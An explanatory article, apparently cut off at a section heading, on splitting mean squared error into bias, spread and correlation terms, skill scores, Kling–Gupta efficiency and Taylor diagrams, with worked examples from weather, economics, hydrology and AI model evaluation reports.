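# Splitting a forecast score into correlation, bias and variance, and applying the split to AI evaluation reports

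## What does it mean to split a forecast score into parts?

Forecast verification is the practice of comparing forecasts with what later happened. Meteorologists developed most of its methods, but the methods work for any number stated in advance, such as a temperature, a river's flow or an AI model's test result. The comparison usually produces a score, a single number for how far off the forecasts were. Splitting a score means writing it as a sum of terms that each measure one kind of error, such as forecasting too high on average or failing to tell high cases from low ones. The meteorologist Allan Murphy introduced the best-known split in weather forecasting, and *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026), a machine-learning paper, proves a closely related one.

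People have long been dissatisfied with single scores. In 1884 J. P. Finley reported that more than 95% of the tornado/no-tornado forecasts in his trial for the central and eastern United States had been correct. Within six months, according to Murphy's *The Finley Affair* (1996), critics were faulting the measure. Tornadoes are rare, so a forecaster who nearly always says "no tornado" will nearly always be right, and the percentage reveals very little about whether that forecaster can predict a tornado.

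### Pairs, averages and spread

A forecast score is calculated from forecast–outcome pairs. Each pair consists of the number forecast for a case and the number later observed for that case, in the same unit. *A general framework for forecast verification* (Murphy and Winkler, 1987) is based on the joint distribution of forecasts and observations, which records how often each forecast value occurs with each observed value. Without the pairing, one could still calculate the average forecast and the average outcome, but could not tell whether the forecaster knew which cases would come out high.

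Suppose someone predicts how an AI model will score, out of 100, on five tasks.

| Task | Forecast | Outcome | Error (forecast minus outcome) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 15 | 225 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 70 | 60 | 10 | 100 |
| 4 | 65 | 70 | −5 | 25 |
| 5 | 85 | 80 | 5 | 25 |
| Mean | 65 | 60 | 5 | 75 |

Here f is a forecast, o is an outcome and n is the number of pairs, which is five. The mean is the sum divided by n, which gives f̄ = 65 for the forecasts and ō = 60 for the outcomes. The bias is the difference between the two means.

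Bias = f̄ − ō = 65 − 60 = 5

This forecaster was five points too high on average. Bias alone is a weak test because errors in opposite directions cancel. *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification* (Brooks and Doswell, 1996) describes a hypothetical forecaster who is 20 degrees too warm on five days and 20 degrees too cold on five others. That forecaster's mean error is zero, the same as if every forecast had been right.

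Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is. It is the average squared distance of the numbers from their mean. The standard deviation (SD) is the square root of the variance, so it is in points rather than squared points.

Var(o) = (1/n) Σ (oᵢ − ō)² = 1000/5 = 200, so SD(o) = 14.1

Var(f) = (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)² = 750/5 = 150, so SD(f) = 12.2

The forecasts vary a little less than the outcomes. Many textbooks calculate variance by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. Splitting a score requires dividing by n everywhere, or the parts will not add up to the score.

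In machine learning, "bias" and "variance" usually describe how a model behaves across many possible training sets. *The Bias-Variance Decomposition*, a tutorial, attributes bias to the choice of model and variance to randomness in the training data. In forecast verification, both words describe one fixed set of forecast-outcome pairs, and no model is retrained.

The forecast–outcome correlation, r, measures how closely the forecasts and outcomes rise and fall together. For each task, we multiply the forecast minus the mean forecast by the outcome minus the mean outcome. The result is positive when both lie on the same side of their means. We then average these results across tasks and divide by the product of the two standard deviations, which removes the units and keeps r between −1 and 1.

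r = [(1/n) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)(oᵢ − ō)] / [SD(f) × SD(o)] = 150/173.2 = 0.866

(The ratio of the two standard deviations is also 0.866 for these five tasks, but it does not equal r in general.) Because r depends only on distances from the means, it does not measure bias. Adding 30 points to every forecast would make the forecasts very inaccurate but leave r at 0.866. *Forecast verification*, an online guide from the international Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, also warns that forecasts with large errors can still have a good correlation coefficient.

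Mean squared error (MSE) is the score to be split.

MSE = (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)² = 375/5 = 75

The MSE is in squared points, so people often quote its square root, here 8.7 points. Squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling and gives large misses more weight. The 15-point miss on task 1 contributes 225 of the 375 total squared error, more than the other four tasks together. Whether that weighting is fair depends on the user. Brooks and Doswell compare a forecaster who is one degree off ten times with another who is exactly right nine times and ten degrees off once. The average size of the error is one degree for both, but the square root of the MSE is 1 degree for the first and 3.16 degrees for the second.

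### Skill, and what to measure it against

An MSE of 75 is neither good nor bad until one knows how hard the cases were. A skill score supplies the comparison by setting the forecasts against a reference forecast, some simple rule that anybody could follow. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, defines it generally as the gain in accuracy over the reference, divided by the gain that perfect forecasts would have brought. Perfect forecasts have an MSE of zero, so for squared error the definition shrinks to this:

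Skill = 1 − MSE / MSE of the reference forecast

Skill is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts as accurate as the reference, and negative for worse ones. If the reference forecast is the mean outcome, 60, for all five tasks, its MSE is 200, which is the variance of the outcomes, and the skill is 1 − 75/200 = 0.625. The forecaster's squared error is therefore five-eighths lower than the reference's. Nobody could have used this reference beforehand, because the mean outcome was not yet known.

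Meteorologists mostly use two references that a forecaster could actually have issued: climatology, the long-run average from past records, and persistence, the last observed value carried forward unchanged. The choice of reference can change whether forecasts look good or poor. The forecaster's predictions look good against a flat average, but suppose the previous version of the AI model had scored 35, 45, 50, 65 and 70 on the five tasks. Persistence would then have an MSE of 55, and the forecaster's skill against it would be negative, at 1 − 75/55 = −0.36.

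Skill also depends on the reference in real data. Brooks and Doswell checked 590 forecasts of the daily high temperature in Oklahoma City. Human forecasters at the National Weather Service had a root mean squared error of 3.80°F, compared with 9.16°F for persistence and 4.04°F for the plain average of two computer-based forecasts. Computed from MSE, the human forecasters' skill is 0.83 against persistence but only 0.12 against the averaged computer forecasts. In *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, Murphy argued that a weighted mix of the two usual references, climatology and persistence, is more accurate than either alone. He noted that this result was already decades old but had barely changed how forecasters computed skill.

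In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) treat a benchmark score as an implicit forecast of how a model will do on later material. They tested 19 open-source language models on 12 datasets of dated items. Predicting next year's accuracy from the latest year alone, a method called persistence, gave a mean absolute error about a third lower than averaging all past years. At monthly resolution, the error was about a fifth lower. On this evidence, a yearly forecaster who beats the historical average by a quarter would still do worse than persistence.

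A skill score computed from few pairs can also be too low on average. Wheatcroft considers two equally good forecasters whose errors are independent and normally distributed. The expected skill of one against the other should be zero, but with n pairs it is 1 − n/(n − 2), or −0.67 for five pairs, because the score becomes very negative when the reference forecaster happens to do very well.

### One score, several faults

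The weakness of MSE is that very different forecasters can get the same score. Here are two more sets of forecasts for the same five outcomes. The shifted forecaster is 8.66 points (the square root of 75) too high on every task. The misordered forecaster gets tasks 1 and 5 exactly right but puts the middle three in reverse order.

| | Original | Shifted | Misordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 55, 50, 70, 65, 85 | 48.7, 58.7, 68.7, 78.7, 88.7 | 40, 63.7, 60, 56.3, 80 |
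| Bias | 5 | 8.7 | 0 |
| SD of forecasts | 12.2 | 14.1 | 12.9 |
| r | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| MSE | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| MSE after subtracting the bias | 50 | 0 | 75 |

All three forecasters have the same MSE and therefore the same skill, 0.625. The shifted forecaster gets the differences between tasks exactly right and needs only to subtract a constant. That would not help the misordered forecaster, whose bias is already zero. Even the best straight-line correction, which both stretches and shifts the forecasts, lowers the MSE only to about 73. To do better, this forecaster has to learn why the task that turned out hardest of the middle three looked easiest. The original forecaster has some of both problems, and subtracting five points removes a third of the error.

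The forecaster reversed three of the five tasks, but r is still 0.80 because the two end tasks, which the forecaster got right, lie farthest from the mean and so affect r the most.

In the Oklahoma City figures, the mean error also hides large individual errors. Persistence had a mean error within 0.15°F of zero, smaller than the human forecasters' 0.49°F, but it had by far the largest squared error of the forecasts. One of the two computer products was too cold by 0.62°F on average. Of its errors of five degrees or less, 64% were too cold, but 11 of its 14 errors above ten degrees were too warm. Adding 0.62°F to every forecast would have corrected the average but made those 11 errors slightly worse.

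In *Mean squared error, deconstructed* (2021), Hodson, Over and Foks, who study models of river flow, consider MSE an ideal objective measure for normally distributed data, but one that gives little insight into what a model does well or badly. Scientists have responded by inventing specialised measures and blending them into composite scores, but the blending is subjective. Hodson and colleagues prefer to keep MSE and split it into parts.

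### Murphy's attributes of forecast quality

Bias, correlation and skill are among the attributes of forecast quality. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good: it may match the forecaster's own judgment (consistency), match what happened (quality), or help somebody decide (value). The guide *Forecast verification* lists nine attributes of quality; Brooks and Doswell, citing the same essay, list ten.

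| Attribute | What it concerns | In the five-task example |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Mean forecast against mean outcome | 5 points |
| Association | Strength of the straight-line relation between forecasts and outcomes | r = 0.866 |
| Accuracy | Closeness of individual forecasts to their outcomes | MSE = 75 |
| Skill | Accuracy relative to a reference forecast | 0.625 against the mean outcome |
| Reliability | Whether cases with a given forecast value average out at that value | Needs repeated forecast values |
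| Resolution | Whether different forecast values lead to different outcomes | Needs repeated forecast values |
| Sharpness | Readiness to forecast values far from the usual one | SD of forecasts = 12.2 |
| Discrimination | Whether different outcomes had different forecasts before them | Needs repeated outcome values |
| Uncertainty | Variability of the outcomes themselves | Variance = 200 |

Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so a forecaster can be sharp and still wrong. Forecasters can't change uncertainty, because it depends only on the outcomes. The attributes also interact. The Developmental Testbed Center, an American centre for testing weather models, warns in *Attributes of Forecast Quality* that adjusting a model to reduce high bias and improve low reliability may worsen accuracy and resolution that were good before.

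A higher-quality forecast is also not always more valuable. The guide's example is fog at airports, where a missed fog has such serious consequences that forecasters may be justified in predicting fog too often, even though this worsens their squared error.

### From weather to AI evaluation reports

In an AI evaluation report, a developer or an outside evaluator publishes a model's results on tests of capability (what it can do) and safety (how it behaves, and what harm it could help someone do). Developers usually call theirs model cards or system cards. Two examples from the summer of 2026 are OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5. A single model can have dozens of results. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) counts 40 rows of language benchmarks for Qwen3.5 and 43 benchmark rows for Kimi K2.5. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez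 Villegas and colleagues (2025) complain that inconsistent reporting often leaves essential questions about such results unanswered.

Most of these numbers are test scores with no matching forecast, so there is no forecast error to split. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, show how much clearer Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on chemical and biological tests become when human experts' scores appear beside them. But an expert's score is not a prediction of the model's score, so the difference between the two is not a forecast error. STREAM, the reporting standard that Reed and colleagues apply, has an item on whether a report includes predictions of near-term future performance. A developer who met it would supply the missing forecasts.

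Some pairs of predictions and outcomes already exist. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) registered predictions of how often a new model would show each of 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, then measured the rates after release. One of its baselines was a persistence forecast, which used the previous model's rates. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* predicts benchmark scores that its method has not seen, with a median absolute error of 4.6 points. Like the summaries above, that single figure doesn't show whether the predictions tended to be too high or put the benchmarks in the wrong order.

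The arithmetic of a split works on any such set of pairs, but the parts are harder to interpret for AI tests than for a run of days in one city. Some tasks are easy for every model and others are hard for every model, so a forecaster can earn a high r just by knowing which are which. Scores on different tasks also tend to move together, so forty benchmarks may provide much less evidence than forty independent ones would. Can the scores in an AI evaluation report be split the way weather forecasts are, and if so, do correlation, bias and variance still point to separate faults?

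## How does Murphy's decomposition split the mean squared error?

The bias is the part of a forecast error that every case shares. Once we subtract it, the remaining squared error depends only on the standard deviation of the forecasts, the standard deviation of the outcomes and the forecast–outcome correlation r.

There are two usual ways to arrange these quantities. The MSE form splits the squared error into three penalties, and the skill form, which Murphy published in 1988, splits the skill score. Both are exact, but they imply different ideal amounts of variation in a forecaster's predictions.

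### The MSE form

Let σf be the standard deviation of the forecasts and σo that of the outcomes. We can split each error into two parts by adding and subtracting the mean forecast and the mean outcome.

fᵢ − oᵢ = (f̄ − ō) + [(fᵢ − f̄) − (oᵢ − ō)]

The first piece is the bias. The piece in square brackets is the difference between the forecast's deviation from the mean forecast and the outcome's deviation from the mean outcome. Squaring the error gives the square of each piece plus twice their product. The product averages to zero over all pairs because deviations from a mean average to zero.

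MSE = bias² + (1/n) Σ [(fᵢ − f̄) − (oᵢ − ō)]²

Expanding the remaining square gives the variance of the forecasts plus the variance of the outcomes, minus twice the average product of the two distances. That average product equals rσfσo by the definition of r.

MSE = bias² + σf² + σo² − 2rσfσo

The last step uses the identity σf² + σo² = (σf − σo)² + 2σfσo.

MSE = bias² + (σf − σo)² + 2σfσo(1 − r)

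For the five tasks, the decomposition gives 75 = 25 + 3.6 + 46.4. The 25 is the square of the five-point bias. The 3.6 is the squared difference in spread, which was 12.2 points for the forecasts and 14.1 for the outcomes. This term would be zero for any forecasts that varied as much as the outcomes did, even if they were high on the wrong tasks. The 46.4 is the penalty for imperfect correlation, and it is zero only if r is 1 or one of the two sets does not vary. This term is also multiplied by both spreads, so the same r below 1 adds more error when forecasts and outcomes vary widely.

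The economist Henri Theil divided each term by the MSE to get its share of the total. Here bias accounts for 33% of the squared error, unequal spread for 5% and imperfect correlation for 62%. Decades later, *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria* (Gupta, Kling and colleagues, 2009) proposed using the same three terms, also expressed as shares of the MSE, to diagnose models of river flow.

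### The skill form

If the reference forecast is the mean outcome, its MSE is σo². The skill of the forecast being evaluated is then 1 − MSE/σo², where MSE is that forecast's own error.

Skill = 2r(σf/σo) − (σf/σo)² − (bias/σo)²

The first two terms are most of a perfect square. Adding and subtracting r² completes it.

Skill = r² − (r − σf/σo)² − (bias/σo)²

For the five tasks, this is 0.625 = 0.75 − 0 − 0.125. The first term, r², measures how closely the forecasts and outcomes follow a straight line, whatever that line is. The second is the conditional bias, the skill lost when forecasts vary too much or too little for their correlation with the outcomes. It is "conditional" because the average error then depends on the forecast, with high forecasts tending to miss in one direction and low forecasts in the other. The third is the unconditional bias, measured relative to the spread of the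 outcomes, so a five-point bias reduces skill a little when outcomes range widely and a lot when they are close together.

Both forms separate the three forecasters who tied on an MSE of 75.

| | Original | Shifted | Misordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MSE form** | | | |
| Bias² | 25 | 75 | 0 |
| Unequal spread | 3.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Imperfect correlation | 46.4 | 0 | 73.4 |
| **Skill form** | | | |
| r² | 0.750 | 1.000 | 0.637 |
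| Conditional bias | 0 | 0 | 0.012 |
| Unconditional bias | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Skill | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Murphy's form is still in everyday use. The Met Office website carries a verification standard for long-range forecasts that lists the mean square skill score, with its decomposition, as one of three core measures. The software package climpred, which is used to check climate predictions, has a function for it.

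### The regression behind the two biases

The skill available after a linear correction is r² because finding the best correction is an ordinary regression of outcomes on forecasts. The correction replaces every forecast f with a + bf, where a and b are chosen to make the squared error as small as possible.

b = rσo/σf and a = ō − bf̄

The corrected forecasts have the same mean as the outcomes, so their bias is zero. For positive r, their standard deviation is bσf, which equals rσo, so their conditional bias is also zero. Stretching and shifting do not change the correlation. Only r² remains in the skill form, and the MSE falls to (1 − r²)σo². In the five-task example, b is 1 and a is −5, so the best linear correction is to subtract the bias.

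The correction works even when r is negative, because b is then also negative and reverses the order of the forecasts. A forecaster with r = −0.8 has an r² of 0.64, but the uncorrected forecasts would mislead anyone who used them.

Economists were using this regression to judge forecasts two decades before Murphy's paper. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, built on work by Theil, whom they credited with the name "optimal linear correction". They described the correction as two steps on a graph of outcomes against forecasts, each of which removes one part of the error. The first step shifts the fitted line until its mean point lies on the diagonal of perfect forecasts, and the second rotates the line until it coincides with the diagonal.

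MSE = bias² + (1 − b)²σf² + (1 − r²)σo²

Since bσf = rσo, the middle term equals (σf − rσo)², which is Murphy's conditional bias multiplied by σo². A slope of 1 therefore means no conditional bias. A slope between 0 and 1 means the forecasts spread too widely for their correlation, and a slope above 1 means they spread too little.

The intercept is easier to misread. Rearranging its formula gives a = −bias + (1 − b)f̄, so the intercept is the bias with its sign reversed only when the slope is 1 or the mean forecast is zero. The misordered forecaster has no bias, yet the regression has a slope of 0.88 and an intercept of 7.3. Economists therefore test jointly whether a = 0 and b = 1.

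Mincer and Zarnowitz applied the split to annual forecasts by business economists, banks, companies and financial magazines. These are some of their results for 1953–63. Letters identify the forecasting groups, and money amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Forecast | SD of outcomes | SD of forecasts | r² | Share from bias | Share from conditional bias | Remaining share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
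| Gross national product, E | 76.4 | 79.3 | 0.972 | 39% | 5% | 55% |
| Gross national product, F | 76.4 | 79.5 | 0.992 | 28% | 14% | 58% |
| Gross national product, G | 76.4 | 82.3 | 0.995 | 5% | 55% | 41% |
| Consumer spending, E | 49.0 | 52.6 | 0.995 | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| Plant and equipment, E | 3.8 | 5.2 | 0.667 | 4% | 44% | 52% |
| Industrial production, E | 21.6 | 21.9 | 0.918 | 2% | 3% | 95% |

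Group E's consumer-spending forecasts had an r² of 0.995, but three-quarters of their squared error was bias, because the group kept forecasting too low. Group G's forecasts of national product had an equally high r² and little bias, but more than half of their squared error arose because the forecasts were spread too widely. Mincer and Zarnowitz expected such high correlations in series that grow strongly over time, and they did not consider r² a generally useful measure of accuracy. They also judged the conditional bias rather negligible overall, which is fair for industrial production but not for plant and equipment or for group G's forecasts of national product.

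None of these forecasters could have made the full correction in advance, because a and b are estimated from the same ten or eleven years of forecasts they would correct. A correction based on past errors improves future forecasts only if both the economy and the forecaster's method stay much the same, as Mincer and Zarnowitz assume.

### Why squared error rewards caution

The original forecaster's predictions varied less than the outcomes did. The MSE form adds a penalty of 3.6 for this, but the conditional bias in the skill form is zero. The two results appear to contradict each other.

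Stretching the five forecasts away from their mean until their standard deviation matches the outcomes' 14.1 gives 53.5, 47.7, 70.8, 65 and 88.1. The bias and r are unchanged, and the spread term falls from 3.6 to zero. But the correlation penalty, which contains σf, rises from 46.4 to 53.6. The MSE therefore rises from 75 to 78.6, so the forecasts are less accurate even though their spread now matches that of the outcomes.

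With the bias and r fixed, the part of the MSE that depends on σf is σf² − 2rσfσo. Its derivative, 2σf − 2rσo, is zero when σf = rσo, so this is the best spread. An imperfect forecaster should therefore vary the forecasts less than the outcomes vary, and a forecaster with no correlation should give the same number every time. The original forecaster's spread of 12.2 is the best spread, 0.866 times 14.1. The skill form measures the spread against this best value, whereas the MSE form measures it against the spread of the outcomes.

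More cautious forecasts can score much better. For example, an unbiased forecaster might have r = 0.5 and forecasts that vary as much as the outcomes. When the means and spreads match, skill equals 2r − 1, a linear relation that *On typical range, sensitivity, and normalization of Mean Squared Error* (2011) describes, so this forecaster has a skill of zero. Halving the distance of every forecast from the mean would raise the skill to 0.25 without any new information.

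Meteorologists call a version of this the double penalty. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score* (Antonio, 2026) connects it to the same result, σf = rσo. Suppose 10 mm of rain falls on one of two neighbouring towns and the forecast puts it on the other. The forecast is wrong by 10 mm in both towns, so its MSE is 100. A forecast of no rain in either town has an MSE of 50, and a forecast of 5 mm in both has an MSE of 25. The forecast of widespread light rain scores best, even though the rain was heavier and fell on only one town.

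Whether this counts as a fault depends on the direction of the regression. Regressing outcomes on forecasts gives the average outcome for a given forecast. At the best spread that slope is 1, so anyone who takes the forecasts at face value will be right on average, apart from any overall bias. Regressing forecasts on outcomes gives the average forecast for a given outcome, and at the best spread that slope is only r². For the five tasks r² is 0.75, so a task with a result 20 points above average would typically have had a forecast only 15 points above average.

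This second slope may matter more for floods. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a model of the Pitten River in Austria, fitted to minimise squared error. The slope of observed on simulated flow was 0.96, close to ideal, but the slope of simulated on observed flow was 0.77, and the model tended to underestimate the highest flows.

The same tendency affects AI weather models, which developers often train on squared error. *Varda-single-1.0* (2026), which describes a new model for Switzerland, reports that the training objective introduced a conditional bias by rewarding smaller absolute values. The term apparently refers here to forecasts that are too low when observed values are large. Murphy's conditional bias is a different quantity, and it can be zero even when a model's extremes are too weak.

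### Potential skill and actual skill

r² measures potential skill, the skill a forecast would have after the best correction. Forecasters often quote a correlation as though it were actual skill, but the two can differ substantially.

Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, studied the anomaly correlation, which weather centres use to rate their models. It is the correlation between the forecast and observed departures from the historical average. They split the skill of a small sample of one American model's forecasts of geopotential height, the altitude at which air pressure drops to a given value. The forecasts were made one to ten days ahead. After about four days, actual skill was considerably lower than the squared anomaly correlation, mainly because of conditional bias. The model kept producing distinct weather features further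 ahead than it could predict them. Shrinking these features towards the historical average would have reduced the squared error, but the maps would have looked less like real weather.

Murphy returned to the subject in *The coefficients of correlation and determination as measures of performance* (1995), which sets out what r and r² leave unmeasured. Others have found it useful that r² ignores the two biases. Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, consider solar-power forecasters who aim for a small average absolute error, not a small squared error. Forecasts made for that purpose vary more, so a score based on squared error puts them at a disadvantage. Mayer and Yang propose scoring everyone as if they had already applied the best linear correction. Their reference is the weighted mix of climatology and persistence that Murphy had recommended in *Climatology,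 persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*. The squared-error version of their score is

Potential skill = 1 − (1 − r²)/(1 − γ²)

where γ is the correlation between each outcome and the earlier outcome that persistence would use as its forecast. The version they recommend takes the square root of the fraction, because solar forecasters usually report root mean squared error.

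Mayer and Yang tested this on a year of day-ahead forecasts from 32,400 variants of a solar-power model. The variant with the lowest squared error had an actual skill of 36.1%, compared with 33.7% for the variant with the lowest absolute error. Their potential skills were 36.4% and 36.1%, so almost all of the gap in actual skill came from how the forecasts had been adjusted. As Mayer and Yang acknowledge, potential skill also makes badly biased forecasts look skilful. A grid operator who receives the forecasts uncorrected gets only the actual skill.

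A model can also pass a test for bias and still forecast worse than one that fails it. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) compares two models that forecast the daily variance of returns on a stock-index future. The model that used trading data from within each day had the better average score, 1.78 against 2.52 (lower is better). Yet the Mincer–Zarnowitz test rejected its forecasts but did not reject its rival's. Miscalibration, the loss that a linear correction would remove, was only 0.03 for the better model and zero for its rival. Discrimination, the gain from telling high cases from low ones, was 6.73 against 5.95. The test detected a real fault, but that fault was much smaller than the better model's advantage in discrimination.

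Dimitriadis and Puke used a different score for variance, but their components have simple counterparts for squared error. Miscalibration is the two biases together, discrimination is r²σo², and the remaining component is the variance of the outcomes. The five-task example becomes 75 = 25 − 150 + 200. Murphy's older split of probability scores (1973) has a similar structure.

### Changing the reference forecast

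Apart from the comparison with persistence, all the skill figures so far for the five tasks use the mean of the same five outcomes as the reference. In 1988 Murphy also derived the skill form for other climatological references, and applied the decompositions to operational forecasts of precipitation probability and minimum temperature. If the reference is a historical average c, it will usually differ from the mean outcome ō. Let d = (c − ō)/σo be that difference in units of σo.

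Skill = [r² − (r − σf/σo)² − (bias/σo)² + d²] / (1 + d²)

Murphy and Epstein include this difference between the historical and sample averages as a separate term. If earlier models had averaged 50 on such tasks, d² would be 0.5, and the original forecaster's skill would rise from 0.625 to (0.625 + 0.5)/1.5 = 0.75. This increase comes from the out-of-date reference, since the forecasts are unchanged, and any imperfect forecaster would gain in the same way.

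A constant reference can also be too easy to beat when the outcomes follow a known pattern. Rivers fed by melting snow are high every spring, so a model can beat the annual mean just by reproducing the seasons. Gupta and colleagues warn against comparing such scores between rivers with different seasonal patterns, and cite several hydrologists who recommend the seasonal average as the reference.

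When the reference is another forecast with its own bias, it is more informative to compare the two forecasts part by part. Persistence beat the original forecaster on the five tasks, with an MSE of 55. Its bias was −7, so 49 of the 55 was squared bias and only 6 was everything else. For the forecaster, the corresponding figures were 25 and 50. The skill of −0.36 is therefore the sum of two contributions:

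(49 − 25)/55 + (6 − 50)/55 = 0.44 − 0.80

The forecaster had less bias than persistence but predicted the differences between tasks much less accurately. Adding seven points to the previous model's scores would have produced very accurate forecasts.

*Varda-single-1.0* splits skill this way at every point on the map, with an existing weather model as the reference. The bias contribution was small compared with the total, and the paper attributes the gain mainly to smaller random errors. It also cautions that a bias contribution near zero means only that the two models have similar biases at that point, which could both be large.

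### Should the parts be put back together?

Hydrologists have argued for years over how to use the components. They use the skill score against the mean outcome, which they call the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, both to judge models and to fit them. Because the score rewards caution, fitting a model to maximise it favours simulated river flows that vary too little.

Gupta and colleagues proposed an alternative, now known as the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE). It measures how far the forecasts are from an ideal in which the correlation, the ratio of the standard deviations and the ratio of the means all equal 1.

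KGE = 1 − √[(r − 1)² + (σf/σo − 1)² + (f̄/ō − 1)²]

The original five forecasts have a KGE of 0.79. The stretched forecasts, which had a worse MSE, have a better KGE of 0.84.

Gupta and colleagues compared the two scores by fitting a simple rainfall-and-runoff model to 49 Austrian river basins, once with each score. The correlations were almost identical. The model's variability was within 10% of the observed value in only 18% of the basins with the squared-error score, but in all of them with KGE. The average flow was off by more than 10% in 16% of the basins with the squared-error score and in none with KGE. In three later years not used for fitting, KGE kept its advantage on variability, but its advantage on bias was slight.

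In a few basins, the two scores moved in opposite directions. For the Zaya River, fitting with KGE improved all three components. The correlation rose from 0.714 to 0.733, and the standard-deviation ratio and the ratio of means both moved closer to 1. But the squared-error skill fell from 0.484 to 0.452. As in the stretched example, the standard-deviation ratio had moved further from the value that minimises squared error, going from 0.871 to 1.026, and the higher correlation did not make up for this.

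KGE also has a weakness: errors in opposite directions can offset each other and raise the score. *When best is the enemy of good* (Cinkus, Mazzilli and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with two artificial floods. Two simulations both make the first flood 25% too small, but one gets the second flood exactly right and the other makes it 20% too large. The one that gets the second flood right is plainly better. In the worse simulation, the excess water in the second flood offsets the shortage in the first, so the ratio of means is 0.98 instead of 0.88 and the standard-deviation ratio is 1.01 instead of 0.89. Its correlation is a little lower, 0.96 against 0.99. From these rounded figures, KGE is about 0.95 for the worse simulation and 0.84 for the better one.

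Cinkus and colleagues tested 130,321 combinations of errors in the two floods. Whenever the first flood was wrong, at least one error in the second flood gave a better KGE score than getting the second flood right, but no such error improved the squared-error score. They recommend using measures less prone to this offsetting, or giving less weight to the components in which it occurs.

KGE also depends on where the scale starts, because it contains a ratio of means. If we recorded the five tasks as percentages wrong instead of percentages right, each error would stay the same size and the MSE would still be 75, but the KGE would drop from 0.79 to 0.77.

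*Mean squared error, deconstructed*, by Hodson and colleagues, proposes avoiding these problems by keeping MSE as the overall score and never recombining its parts into another score. They applied several splits to three streamflow models at 1,021 gauges across the United States and showed that simple components can be combined into more specific ones. For example, splitting by both season and variability gives a component for seasonal variability.

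The two-flood example supports them on ranking. Offsetting errors can make the bias or the spread look good in any decomposition, but the terms of the MSE must add up to the actual squared error, so whatever disappears from one term has to appear in another. A composite with freely chosen weights doesn't have this constraint. The MSE still favours cautious forecasts after it is split, so an engineer who needs realistic flood peaks has good reason to fit a model to something other than the MSE. Gupta and colleagues offered KGE mainly to illustrate that problem, not as the best replacement. They too want hydrologists to report the correlation, bias and variability alongside any overall score.

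## What does a Taylor diagram show, and what does it leave out?

The components of a forecast error are often easier to compare in a picture than in a table. With thirty forecasters, a table of correlations, biases and spreads holds about ninety numbers. In *Summarizing multiple aspects of model performance in a single diagram*, Taylor (2001) introduced a graph that plots each forecaster as one point. The point's position shows the spread of the forecasts, their correlation with the outcomes, and the error left after subtracting the bias. Climate scientists now routinely use the diagram to compare climate models.

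### Three statistics in one triangle

The diagram starts from the MSE with the bias taken out. The square root of what remains is the centred error, E.

E² = MSE − bias² = σf² + σo² − 2rσfσo

A Taylor diagram plots the outcomes as a reference point on the horizontal axis, at distance σo from the origin. It plots the forecasts as a second point, at distance σf from the origin on a line at angle φ to the axis, where cos φ = r. The forecast point is therefore rσf across and σf√(1 − r²) up, and Pythagoras' theorem gives its squared distance from the reference point.

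Distance² = (rσf − σo)² + (1 − r²)σf² = σf² + σo² − 2rσfσo

This equals E², so the distance between the two points is the centred error. The formula is the law of cosines, which gives the third side of a triangle from the other two sides and the angle between them.

The angle also has a geometric meaning, as *Taylor Diagram and Wasserstein Distance for Model Evaluation* (Chen, King and Yu, 2026) explains. In the five-task example, the forecasts differ from their mean by −10, −15, 5, 0 and 20, and the outcomes differ from theirs by −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20. If we treat each list as an arrow in five-dimensional space, the angle between the arrows is 30 degrees, and its cosine is r, 0.866. The diagram shows these two arrows in two dimensions, with both lengths divided by √5.

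Taylor also normalised the diagram by dividing every length by σo. The reference point then always lies at distance 1, so forecasts in different units fit on the same graph. The table gives the normalised positions of the three forecasters who tied on an MSE of 75, and of the persistence forecast that beat them.

| | Original | Shifted | Misordered | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **On the diagram** | | | | |
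| Distance from the origin (σf/σo) | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Angle | 30° | 0° | 37° | 9° |
| Distance from the reference point (E/σo) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| **Not on the diagram** | | | | |
| Bias/σo | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0 | −0.49 |
| Root mean squared error/σo | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

### Rainfall over India

Taylor's main example is the yearly cycle of rainfall over India in 28 climate models. He subtracted each model's annual mean, leaving only the rise and fall from month to month. On an ordinary graph with 28 curves, readers could see that most models simulated a monsoon but could hardly follow any one model.

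The faults were easy to find on the diagram. Models A, B and C lay at similar angles, so they timed the rains about equally well. But B lay too close to the origin because its seasonal swing was much too small, and C lay too far out because its swing was far too large. Model D had roughly the right swing, but its monsoon came too early, which put it at a wide angle. Someone improving these models would therefore look for what makes the monsoon too strong in C and too early in D.

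Taylor also checked how reliable the positions on the diagram were. Six runs of one model from different starting conditions were close together on the diagram, so chance probably does not explain the larger gaps between models. The reference point was less certain, because a second record of Indian rainfall had a correlation of 0.997 with the first but a substantially smaller seasonal swing. If both records are equally believable, a model should not be expected to match either one more closely than they match each other.

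### The missing bias

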